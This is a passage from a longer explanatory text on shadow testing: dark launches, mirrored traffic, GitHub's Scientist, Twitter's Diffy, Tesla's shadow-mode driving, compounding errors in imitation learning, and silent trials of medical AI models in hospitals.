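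## Dark launches and mirrored traffic in software

Web companies learn much of what they want to know about a new version of a program in seconds, because the old and new versions can answer the same request almost at once, whereas a bank may wait a year to learn whether a challenger model's borrowers repay. Web companies' engineers have worked out how to copy live requests without disturbing users, and how to tell real disagreements between two systems from chance ones.

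### Facebook's hidden chat

Facebook released its chat feature to all 70 million users in April 2008. It had no older chat system to compare the new one with, and its main worry was whether the servers could handle the load. One of its engineers explained in Facebook (2008) that keeping people updated on which of their friends were online took more computing than sending messages. The simplest design would notify every friend whenever someone arrived or left. If 3 million people were online, each with 200 friends, and each arrived or left once every ten minutes, the servers would have to send a million notifications a second.

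The engineers tested the servers with a *dark launch*, which means running a new feature on live traffic before users can see it. When someone opened an ordinary Facebook page, the page connected to the chat servers, requested the list of friends who were online and simulated sending messages, without showing anything on the screen. According to slides by two of the engineers, available from the messaging company ProcessOne (2025), this testing began in February 2008, a user sent the first message on 6 April and the full release followed on 23 April.

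The timing of the connections reflected how people really browsed the site, which a lab test would have had to simulate. But the messages were made up, so the team still had to guess how much people would write to each other once they could.

### Copying a live request

When a company is replacing a program that already works, it can use *request mirroring*, also called traffic mirroring or shadowing. Suppose the retailer's website has a program that estimates delivery dates, and a customer opens the page for a jacket. Software in front of the program, called a proxy, receives the request for a date and handles it in four steps:

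1. The proxy makes a copy of the request.
2. It sends the original to the old version and shows the customer that version's answer, "Thursday".
3. It sends the copy to the new version and doesn't wait for a reply, so a slow or broken new version can't hold up the page.
4. The new version's answer, "Wednesday", goes into a log and the customer never sees it.

Istio, a program that routes requests between other programs, can send copies of live requests to a new version of a service. According to Istio's *Mirroring*, the copy travels outside the path that the user's request depends on. In an older edition of the guide, the proxy adds "-shadow" to the host name in the copied request and discards the reply. To compare answers, an engineer must therefore have the new version log its own, each with a request number that matches it to the old version's answer.

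AWS's *Shadow tests* explains that SageMaker, Amazon's service for running machine-learning models, returns only the current model's responses and can log the candidate's itself or discard them, as the user chooses. AWS's *Create a shadow test* says a test lasts seven days by default and 30 at most. Seven days include a weekend but may miss the end of the month, and even 30 would be too short to cover a payroll team's yearly cycle.

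The user also chooses what share of requests to copy. Copying 5% takes few resources and soon exposes common crashes, but it doesn't show whether the new version could handle all the traffic. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* lists seeing how a system scales as one benefit of copying everything.

Mirroring hides the new version's responses from users but doesn't stop the new version from acting on requests. If a copied request places an order and both versions can write to the live order database, the customer may receive the order twice. The extra reads may also slow down a database that both versions share, which delays users even though they aren't waiting for the new version.

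### Old and new code on one request

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, took a different approach when it rewrote the code that decides who may open which project. GitHub's *Scientist* (2016) describes the library the company built for this. Ordinary tests cover only the cases a programmer thought of. GitHub was also concerned about errors in its stored data, because users come to rely on how the old code handles a faulty record, and a programmer who doesn't know about the fault won't test for it.

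With the Scientist library, a programmer marks the old code as the control and the new code as the candidate. When a request arrives, the library runs both in random order, times them, compares the results and records any mismatch. The user always gets the control's result, even if the candidate crashes, and the library logs the crash. If both fail with the same error, the library counts that as a match, since the new code is behaving like the old.

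Unlike mirroring, Scientist normally makes the user wait for both versions to run. In an interview for InfoQ's *GitHub's Scientist Aims to Help Refactoring Critical Paths* (2016), the GitHub engineer Jesse Toth said that an experiment takes twice as long if the two versions perform alike, and that running it on 1% or 5% of traffic can be enough. According to the copy of the library's manual distributed by Debian, Scientist doesn't protect against a candidate version that takes too long.

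GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes one such experiment. The company was replacing the code that merges two sets of changes to a project, or reports a conflict if they clash. It first ran the experiment on 1% of requests. Most mismatches arose because the old code timed out on merges that the new code completed. Others arose because one version ran slightly after the other and stamped its merge with a later time. The engineers removed those by giving both versions the same timestamp.

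They then raised the share of requests and spent four days fixing problems logged the night before. In one case, the old code had reported a successful merge for a file with 768 conflicts. It returned the number of conflicts in a form that goes back to zero after 255, so 768, which is three times 256, came out as 0, meaning no conflicts. In another case, the new code wrongly reported thousands of conflicts in a simple merge because its programmers had left out a step. The experiment ended after it had run on all requests for a full day without a mismatch. By then, Scientist had compared tens of millions of merges, and the team had also found two serious errors in the old code that nobody had noticed for years.

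GitHub warns against using Scientist on any code that changes data, because new code that writes to the live database can alter what users see. The merge experiment did not strictly follow this rule, since its new code stored a record of each merge. These records were presumably harmless, because they affect nobody until a project's history points to them. For other changes, the manual suggests writing to the old and new systems at the same time and comparing them when someone reads the data. A shadow test of an agent must instead intercept its payments and emails before they go out.

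### Diffy and differences due to chance

The mismatched times in GitHub's merges did not indicate a fault. Scientist's manual suggests first running the old code against itself to find out how common such differences are. Twitter built that comparison permanently into its own tool, Diffy.

Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that sends every request to three running programs. The candidate runs the new code, while the primary and the secondary both run the old code. The tool compares the primary with the candidate to look for faults. It also compares the primary with the secondary, where any difference must come from something other than the new code, such as the clock, a random number or live data that changed between the two readings.

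Diffy counts differences over all requests. Twitter gives the example of a response that contains a value set at random to true or false. The two old copies disagree about that value on 50% of requests, and so do the old and new versions, so Diffy ignores the difference. A seemingly simpler method is to ignore each request on which the two old copies differ and attribute any other differences to the new code. With that method, a quarter of all requests would appear to show faults in new code that has none, because the old copies match on half of all requests and the new code differs from them by chance on half of those.

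Suppose that over 10,000 requests, the new version differs from the old one on 500, and the two old copies differ from each other on 300. Subtracting suggests that the new code caused differences on 200 requests. This is only a rough guide, because the new code may be more or less erratic than the old.

Suppose two copies of the old code differ on about 3% of requests because each gives an anomalous answer on a random 1.5%. If the new code differs from an old copy on about 5%, its only fault may be that it is more erratic, giving anomalous answers on 3.5% of requests. But if it never gives anomalous answers, chance explains only 1.5 points of the 5%, and the new code has changed the answer on the other 3.5% of requests.

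Subtraction also undercounts faults if the new code breaks on the same requests that make the old copies vary. If the new code were wrong on all 300 of those requests and on 200 others, it would have 500 faults, but subtraction would give only 200.

The uncertainty in this gap also depends on the number of requests. With 10,000 requests, the two-point gap is uncertain by about half a point either way. With 200, the same percentages mean ten differences against six, and chance could easily produce a gap that size.

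Diffy counts each type of difference separately, which makes the results easier to interpret. If all 300 differences between the old copies are in the delivery date, and the old and new versions differ there about as often, the programmer can ignore them. If the other 200 differences between the old and new versions are in the price, where the old copies never differ, the new code has almost certainly changed how it calculates prices.

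Like Scientist, Twitter's Diffy is mainly a tool for code that only reads. By default, it skips the three types of web request that normally create, change or delete data, according to its project page. Twitter has since archived the project, but its original author maintains a successor called Opendiffy.

### Running the agent twice

Language-model agents vary in the same way. An agent given the same case twice may word its reply differently or even choose a different action. AWS therefore advises teams testing agents to compare the meaning of outputs rather than the exact text, so that "Your $80 refund is on its way" matches "We're refunding your $80".

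Engineers replacing one version of an agent with another can copy Diffy's design directly by running the old version twice and the new one once. The refund desk is comparing its agent with workers, but it can still run the agent twice to see how consistent it is.

In the first run, the agent disagreed with the workers on 800 of the 10,000 requests. Suppose a second run also produces 800 disagreements, but only 650 of them are on the same requests. The agent has switched to the worker's decision on 150 requests and away from it on another 150. The agreement rate is 92% both times, even though the agent's decision changed on 300 requests.

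| First run | Second run | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with worker | Agrees with worker | 9,050 |
| Agrees with worker | Disagrees | 150 |
| Disagrees | Agrees with worker | 150 |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 650 |

The 150 requests on which the agent matched the worker only in the first run are more worrying, because a single run would have counted them as agreements and nobody would have reviewed them. The 650 repeated disagreements are the best place to look for a misread policy. Some may still be due to chance, since an agent that is effectively choosing at random between two answers will disagree with the worker on both runs a quarter of the time. A third or fourth run would help separate chance disagreements from consistent ones.

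At 12 cents a case, a second run of the whole month costs $1,200. Rerunning only the 800 disagreements costs $96 but misses all 150 lucky agreements. For another $120, the retailer could add a random 1,000 of the 9,200 agreements. It would expect the agent to change its decision on about 16 of them, which is enough for a rough estimate of how many such cases there are in total.

Both runs have to start from the same records, or the second may find the worker's refund already on file, as can happen in a replay. The retailer can start both runs at the same time or give the second a copy of the records saved before the first began.

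Running the agent a second time on the same request measures only how consistent it is. An agent that overlooks the clause on faulty goods every time is consistent but wrong. The workers' judgments vary too, and to measure that variation the retailer would need a second person to judge the same request.

### Shadow running for machine-learning models

Old code is a useful standard for judging a rewrite that is supposed to behave the same way, but much less useful for judging a machine-learning model built to make better decisions than the old system, or to make decisions that no system made before.

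*Shadow mode deployments*, by Neal Lathia, describes text classifiers that decided whether to send customers an automatic answer. His team had trained them on old conversations that staff had tagged by hand, sometimes unreliably, and didn't know how they would perform on recent ones. The team ran the classifiers in shadow and had staff check a sample, rather than wait to collect new data. Lathia recommends releasing any such system in one of three states: off, on or in shadow.

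The staff's checks measured precision and recall within days because a person can judge a conversation by reading it. But the measurements depend on which conversations staff check. Suppose a classifier sees 10,000 conversations and would answer 1,000 of them automatically. Staff check 200 of the 1,000 and approve 180, so its precision is about 90%, and about 900 of the 1,000 answers would be appropriate. These checks can't measure recall because they leave out the conversations that the classifier should have answered but didn't.

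To estimate recall, staff also have to read some of the other 9,000 conversations. If they read 300 and find six that deserved an automatic answer, the classifier probably missed about 180. Its recall is then 900 out of 1,080, or 83%. Because the estimate rests on six conversations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 93%. The refund desk has the same reason to review some of the cases where the agent and the worker agree, since both may have missed the same clause.

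Amazon Web Services (AWS) added shadow testing to SageMaker as a standard feature on 30 November 2022. In *Introducing Amazon SageMaker support for shadow testing* (2022), AWS said this would save customers the weeks they might spend building their own system. The feature is meant mainly to catch technical problems, such as delays, high error rates and configuration mistakes, and AWS suggests using it after a model has passed tests on stored data. A retailer could therefore get good results from a shadow test without learning whether the model's decisions were any good.

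### The user's missing response

Dark launches and mirrored traffic are best at finding problems with load, delay, crashes and badly formed output. For an agent on the refund desk, they would show whether the agent's searches slow down the order database during the January rush, how long each case takes and how often the agent stops halfway. They would also catch an agent that enters "eighty dollars" in a payment system that accepts only 80.00, provided the shadow software checks each intercepted command against the payment system's rules.

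None of this shows how people would respond. If the agent decides the jacket case in two minutes and the worker takes 38, the log can record both times, but the customer experienced only the worker's 38 minutes. The log can't show whether a faster refund would have kept her as a customer, or whether the agent's reply would have confused her and led her to write again.

Lathia wanted the automatic answers to encourage customers to solve problems themselves, and shadow running couldn't show whether they would. He proposes it as a first step, to check that the system makes good decisions before an A/B test randomly assigns customers to the new system or the old one. He also notes that companies may be unable or unwilling to run such a test where regulation prevents it, as it may in credit scoring, or where cases are few and mistakes expensive, as in fraud monitoring. In those fields, shadow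 results may be most of the evidence a company has for deciding whether to launch.

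## Shadow mode in cars and the problem of sequences

A drive is a long series of connected decisions, because how someone steers affects what the car's cameras record next, whereas a web request is over once a program has answered it. Tesla announced in 2016 that it would run driving software in shadow on its customers' cars. Researchers have since measured how well software's agreement with an expert driver predicts how it drives by itself.

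### Tesla's silent comparison

In October 2016 Tesla said every car it made from then on would carry the hardware for full self-driving. *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* (Chapman, 2016) reports that the software would at first run in shadow and gather data on when it might have avoided or caused an accident if it had been driving. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Tesla could let the software act once it had enough data to convince regulators that the software would prevent crashes and deaths.

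Tesla had described such a comparison for automatic braking a month earlier. It wanted its cars to rely more on radar, which detects objects through rain and smoke but makes metal ones seem larger than they are. The bottom of a soda can on the road may look like a large, dangerous obstacle, Fortune (2016) reported. Tesla's post, reproduced in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, explained that the cars would at first only record the positions of road signs, bridges and other stationary objects. Each car would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. Once several cars had driven safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a list of harmless ones. When the data showed that false alarms would be rare, the cars would start to brake, mildly at first.

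If the software would have braked for an overhead sign and the driver passes under it safely, that is a false alarm. If the driver brakes hard and the software would have carried on, it may have missed a danger. Missed dangers are harder to count. Suppose a lorry stops ahead and the driver brakes three seconds before a collision. The software might have braked a second later, still in time, but by then the driver has slowed the car and the emergency is over. The log then records a missed danger, even though the software might have prevented the collision.

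Tesla argued for the method in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles covering 2017, which Automotive Testing Technology International quotes. The company had tested no cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads that year. Instead, it said, hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running features in the background without moving the controls, and it could draw on billions of miles of driving. This let it safely compare new features with Autopilot, its existing driver-assistance system, and with how people drive in many conditions. Tesla argued that it could develop software more efficiently this way than with a few autonomous cars in a few places.

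The company kept to this approach. Its only autonomous test in California in 2019 was a 12.2-mile demonstration run, according to the letter for that year, published by Electrek. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* reports that the company has logged no test miles with the state since.

Scientific American's *When It Comes to Safety, Autonomous Cars Are Still "Teen Drivers"* cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as ordinary cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Tesla's customers cover that distance many times over, but their shadow miles can't count towards the 275 million because a person was driving and the software could not have caused a death.

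The same objection applies to much smaller errors. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a paper on driving simulators, notes that every scene a driver meets follows from what the driver did before, including the driver's errors. In shadow mode, the scenes follow from what the human did, so the software starts afresh from the human's position many times a second. If the software would have drifted 20 centimetres to the right, the next image still shows the car in the middle of the lane, because the human kept it there.

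### How errors compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much damage this can hide. They considered a system that learns to copy an expert over a task of T steps. Each step gets a penalty between 0, when all is well, and 1, when things are as bad as they can be. The system's error rate, e, is the share of steps on which it would act differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. In a shadow drive, the human is the expert, so e is the share of cases in which the system and the human disagree.

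Ross and Bagnell proved that when the system acts by itself, its expected penalty over the whole task can exceed the expert's by up to eT², where e is the error rate and T is the number of steps. For a ten-step task with an error rate of 0.01, that bound is 0.01 × 100, or 1.0. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the extra penalty would be at most 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, a tenth as much.

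The difference arises because one mistake can take the system into a situation the expert never entered, where it has no example to copy and may go wrong at every remaining step. The chance of a first mistake in the ten steps is at most 0.1, and that mistake can lead to at most ten wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.

The expected number of mistakes gets that high only if the system first goes wrong at the very start. A system that errs 10% of the time on the first step, and never afterwards on the expert's path, has an average error rate of 1% on that path. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is only a little over 0.5, because a late mistake has few steps left to affect.

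The gap widens quickly as tasks get longer. With 100 steps and the same 1% error rate, the extra cost would be at most 1 without compounding, but with compounding the bound is 100. That is the highest cost 100 steps can have, so 99% agreement guarantees nothing. To lower the bound to 1, the system would have to agree with the expert on 99.99% of steps. Office agents that handle a case in several steps have the same problem.

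This worst case assumes that the penalty for a step has an upper limit and that the tasks in the test resemble those the system will face later. The proof allows for a system that never recovers from a mistake. If the system usually recovered after two bad steps, the extra penalty for the ten-step task would be about 0.2. The proof also treats every departure from the expert as potentially disastrous, although a car that chooses the other lane may be just as safe. Ross and Bagnell's result therefore shows how badly a system can perform, but predicting how a particular car will drive takes an experiment.

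### Experiments from 2018 and 2023

Two older studies compared open-loop scores, which a shadow drive can produce, with closed-loop driving in a simulator. The systems they tested are now outdated, but the studies' designs show clearly how the two kinds of score diverge.

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, a city traffic simulator. They measured how much each model's steering differed from an expert program's on recorded drives (its open-loop score). Then they had each model drive 25 trips in a town and weather it had not trained on, and counted how many it completed. They left out the half of the models with the worst open-loop scores because the interesting choice is among the good ones.

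The two results had a correlation of only 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right. A side camera shows roughly what the front camera would see if the car had turned off course, so these images test the model in situations the expert avoided.

Codevilla and his colleagues also compared two models with similar open-loop errors. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The second model's steering was badly wrong for only a moment in a bend, which hardly changed its average error over hours of driving. An agreement rate for a shadow drive would hide the same fault, because most of the drive is on straight road, where almost any model agrees with the driver.

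Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the ranking could even reverse. They tested planners, the software that chooses the car's path, on 1,118 traffic scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a plan matches what the human driver did over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score measures safety, progress and comfort when the planner drives. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

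| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned from human driving | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Fixed rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Tries out several rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned corrections to the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of the four, although its only inputs were its own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. In one illustrated scenario, it planned to follow the human's lane, but small errors built up once it was driving, and it left the road. IDM chose a different lane from the human's, which lowered its open-loop score, but it drove on safely.

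*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, acknowledges that IDM may have had an unfair advantage in the closed-loop test because the other cars also followed IDM's rules. But Dauner and his colleagues also ran the test with the other cars replaying their recorded paths, and IDM still beat PDM-Open by 76 to 50.

PDM-Hybrid is the most informative of the four. Its learned corrections apply only to the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controls never use. The corrections doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but did not change how the car drove.

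Better ways of scoring the recordings help somewhat. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, returned to Codevilla's question with 82 models and longer, harder routes. Two of the measures that had worked best for him now correlated with driving quality at only 0.22 and 0.56. A measure that gave more weight to errors where the model was unsure reached 0.69. To estimate how unsure the model was, they ran it several times on the same image, with random parts of the model switched off, and checked how much its answers varied. A developer could do this with shadow recordings too, since the model doesn't have to drive.

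### Cheaper approximations to closed-loop testing

Closed-loop tests on real roads can hurt people, and tests in a simulator take a lot of computing. Since 2025 researchers have tried to get most of the benefit for less. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a test in two stages:

1. The planner receives real images from a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds.
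2. It then plans again from several artificial images, which show the scene from places near where the human driver was four seconds later. Some are up to two metres to the side.

The second score gives the most weight to the artificial images closest to where the planner's first plan would have taken the car. The test therefore checks whether the planner can recover from a small error of its own, and the researchers can prepare the images in advance.

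Cao and colleagues compared their test with full closed-loop simulation across 83 planners. The test's scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, against 70% for the best open-loop method. The test needed 13 plans per scenario, compared with 80 for the full simulation, but preparing the images took one to two hours of computing per scene. The researchers do not claim that the scores predict driving on real roads.

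They released the test as the second version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark. The first version takes a single four-second plan and calculates whether it would lead to a collision or take the car off the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight systems and found that their ranking on the first version closely matched their ranking in a closed-loop simulator (correlation 0.90). Eight systems is a small sample, and some ranked differently on the two tests. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM and fifth in the simulator, probably because it drove so cautiously that it lost points for being slow.

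More recent results are less encouraging. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on an ordinary manoeuvre, turning at a junction. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, the models' plans succeeded 86% to 95% of the time. When the same models drove through turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 9% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rules for passing were more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time, so the simulators can't have been the main reason for the failures.

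Gao and colleagues also measured the effect that Ross and Bagnell had described. Inside junctions, one model's plan left a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2% to 3% of images when it started from the human's positions, as it always would in a shadow drive. The figure was 12% when the model drove on from its own positions.

Errors did not compound everywhere, though. In one simulator, four models passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns of the same length. A car that drifts on a straight road usually steers back. Turning the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, while moving it five centimetres sideways made almost no difference. The most important factor is whether the system can recover at the point where it goes wrong, which an average error rate doesn't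 show.

Training on recorded drives raised one model's pass rate on turns in one simulator from 19% to 51%. The researchers then trained it partly on situations it had got itself into, with a teacher program supplying the right response, which raised the rate to 76%. Shadow driving can't supply such examples, because the human is driving and the software's mistakes never affect where the car goes.

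Simulators also have weaknesses. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that their results depend on how they model the car's controls and on chance events in traffic. It recommends using at least one test on recorded drives together with one in which the traffic reacts to the car.

### What shadow driving is good for

Shadow driving works best for questions whose answers don't depend on who is steering. The clearest example is what the software perceives. If it takes a bridge for an obstacle at 150 metres, the car soon passes underneath and the later images show the mistake. A pedestrian the software missed at 40 metres may be obvious at 15. Codevilla and colleagues describe this kind of testing on recorded data as extremely fruitful, but it requires software with a separate perception stage, because a model that goes straight from images to steering has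 no list of objects to check.

Even then, the recordings show the road only from where people drove. Software that recognises a cyclist from the middle of the lane may miss one after letting the car drift to the edge.

A large fleet also finds more rare scenes. If a ladder lay in the road once in every ten million miles, RAND's 100 test cars, driving day and night, would come across about two a year, while a billion miles of customers' driving would include about 100. The cars can't send back everything they record, so the software has to select, for instance by saving the moments when the driver swerved and the software would have gone straight. In its letter for 2018, published by Electrek, Tesla mentions collecting data on road situations it was specifically looking for.

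Engineers can then rebuild those scenes from the shadow drive in a simulator and let the software drive through them to see, for example, whether it gets around the ladder. Gao and colleagues used simulators with scenes reconstructed from real drives in this way.

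## Silent trials of AI in hospitals

In a *silent trial*, the medical version of a silent shadow, a hospital runs an AI model on patients in real time but hides its output from the clinicians treating them. Many medical models make a single prediction from a scan or a patient's record, so their errors are less likely to build up than a car's. But a model can fail in a new setting over something as small as a file format, and it can flag a danger that the patient's doctor has missed.

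### A kidney model in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes testing a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children that analyses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. In some children the swelling goes away by itself, while others have a blockage that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation, a needle and a catheter. A model that recognised blockages from the first images could spare some children those tests and let others have surgery sooner.

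The team trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. On a random fifth of those scans, it had an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated patients as usual, while separate researchers ran the model on the images from each visit and later recorded who had surgery. On these 523 scans, the AUC fell to 0.50. The model classified every kidney as blocked, so it caught every blockage but cleared none of the other kidneys.

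The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, down from 61). More of the blocked kidneys were on the right side (42%, up from 36%). The images also looked different, although they had gone through the same cropping and adjustment. To test these explanations, the team changed the model or the images and measured the AUC again.

| Change | AUC in the first silent trial |
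|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Model also receives age and side | 0.51 |
| Same, with every age set to zero | 0.57 |
| Same, with every side set to zero | 0.54 |
| Images saved as JPEG files, with age and side | 0.85 |
| Images saved as JPEG files, without age or side | 0.84 |

The training images had been JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep all of it. Kwong and colleagues list all three differences as problems they corrected, but their results suggest that the file format was almost entirely responsible.

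Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing such differences before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. That is probably true of the file format, which takes minutes to check once someone thinks of it. The trial was useful because it revealed the problem without anyone having to anticipate it.

The team had used the same scans to find and fix the fault, so the AUC of 0.85 was not an independent result. They therefore retrained the model on all the data so far and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans, in which its AUC was 0.91.

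Even that figure is a poor guide to how useful the model would be in a clinic. In the second trial, the model flagged 97% of the blocked kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. With 75 scans of blocked kidneys and 636 of unblocked ones, it raised about 73 correct alarms and 293 false ones, so only one alarm in five was right. Its negative results were much more reliable, since only about two of the 345 or so kidneys it cleared were blocked. A doctor might therefore use it to decide which children can skip further tests, but should be cautious about ordering surgery because of an alarm.

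The 75 scans of blocked kidneys came from only 28 children, but the analysis treated repeated scans of the same child as independent. The model caught every blockage in girls, but only six scans of girls showed one. Kwong and colleagues write that the model correctly cleared more than half of the unblocked kidneys in every group of patients, but their table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side.

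The team counted a kidney as blocked if the child eventually had surgery. The decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, so a model can score well by predicting an unnecessary operation. Running the trial silently at least kept the model from influencing that decision. If surgeons had operated because they saw a high score, the surgery would have counted as a correct prediction.

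The researchers also asked families about using AI in their care, and 68% of the 44 respondents supported it. Some of the others feared that AI would replace contact with their doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The questionnaire had not been validated, but the team learned from it what they would have to explain to parents before a live trial, which they couldn't have found in the model's logs.

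### How hospitals run and report these trials

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) covers 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025, selected from 891 articles found in three databases. The studies differed in what they called silent trials, their reasons for running them and what they reported. Most reported the AUC and similar technical measures. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the hospital's patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The studies also paid less attention to how staff would use the system and what patients thought of it.

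A hospital can calculate a model's AUC from the diagnoses already in its records, but if a doctor missed the disease, the hospital will count the model's correct alarm as a false one. Finding the correct diagnosis may take a later scan, longer follow-up or a panel of experts.

Checking a model's prediction sometimes requires a test that nobody ordered. Joshi and colleagues give the example of models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that costs about 20 times as much. If the model flags someone whose doctor saw no reason for the scan, a silent trial can't show whether the model was right. This is the same problem of selective labels that the bank had, and these patients are the ones the model would be most useful for.

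Silent trials have no formal guidelines. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, calls this concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). She says some of the trials used measures with no clinical value, while others did the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly at how hospitals evaluate AI after developers build it, and found only 18 studies that met its criteria. It too describes the concept of silent evaluation as unsettled. Direct evidence from live use was limited and came mostly from rich countries and radiology.

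An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is writing guidance. In the group's founding commentary (*Artificial Intelligence, in context*, 2025), McCradden, London and colleagues argue that hospitals lack local evidence on whether a system is accurate, fair and safe for their own patients. A silent trial can provide some of that evidence. It also lets a hospital choose the score at which the system should raise an alarm and check whether the system fits into the working day.

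A model's accuracy depends partly on the hospital, which is a strong reason to test it locally. Two hospitals may use different scanners, serve patients of different ages or save images in different formats. Kwong and colleagues cite a widely adopted model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, which a hospital could not have known from the developer's figures.

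*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends a silent trial of a locked model, one that nobody changes during the test. The checks include delays, missing data, results for different groups of patients, and how often the model is run on a kind of patient it wasn't built for. They also cover calibration, which means that if the model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition.

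### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A trial in England's National Health Service used shadow mode mainly to decide how to set up a system. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, tested software that looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray, such as a mass or fluid around the lung. The hospitals wanted it to move suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue for a radiologist's report. None of the 124 findings is "cancer", so the hospitals first had to choose which findings should give an X-ray priority.

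The software ran silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested at seven NHS trusts in June and July 2024. The researchers also ran it on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. They could then see how many known cancers each set of findings would catch and how many ordinary X-rays it would move forward.

| Findings that give priority | Known cancers caught | Ordinary X-rays moved forward |
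|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A group of specialists chose the set of 32 findings. It catches 65 more of the 1,282 cancers than the set of 18 but moves twice as many X-rays forward in the queue. A set of 41 would catch only 18 more cancers and move another 2,247 X-rays forward over the two months. If too many X-rays have priority, they wait almost as long as before.

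The silent run measured only this workload. It was too short to show who had cancer, so the researchers assumed that 1% of the patients did. From that, they estimated that the software would leave 79% of the cancer-free X-rays in the ordinary queue, and that 99.95% of the X-rays it left there would be free of cancer. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because software that flagged nothing would score 99%.

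For the older X-rays, the researchers included only cancers where the original report had mentioned an abnormality that needed follow-up. That makes sense for software that reorders a radiologist's queue, but it means the 95.9% does not show whether the software can find cancers that radiologists overlook. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists chose the 32 findings using the same data that produced the results. Some of the paper's authors work for the companies that supply the software and the platform it runs on.

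### When the silent system flags a danger

Bramley and colleagues note that some of the X-rays they counted as false alarms may show cancers that nobody had diagnosed. They had anonymised the data before analysing them, which would have made it hard to trace and warn any such patient. In any silent trial, someone has to decide whether to intervene when the system flags a danger the doctor has missed. The trial at Penda Health raised the same question, because the tool logged alerts that half the clinicians never saw.

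The argument for warning the doctor is that a hospital would be expected to act if it learned of a likely tumour in any other way, and that the patient gains nothing from a clean comparison. The problem remains even if nobody reads the output until the trial is over, because the hospital chose that arrangement.

But the trial is meant to test whether the warnings can be trusted. In the first Toronto trial, acting on every alarm would have meant treating all 523 scans as showing blocked kidneys and perhaps sending healthy children for invasive tests. Even a good system can produce mostly false alarms when the disease is rare.

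A sensible compromise is to have a specialist who isn't treating the patients review the disagreements and pass on only the serious ones. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist reviewed them all in less than five hours, at about three seconds each, and found 47 that mattered. Passing every discrepancy to the treating doctors would have meant more than 100 pointless warnings for each useful one. The review was quick because a radiologist can dismiss most such discrepancies at a glance. Reviewing a complicated patient record would take much longer.

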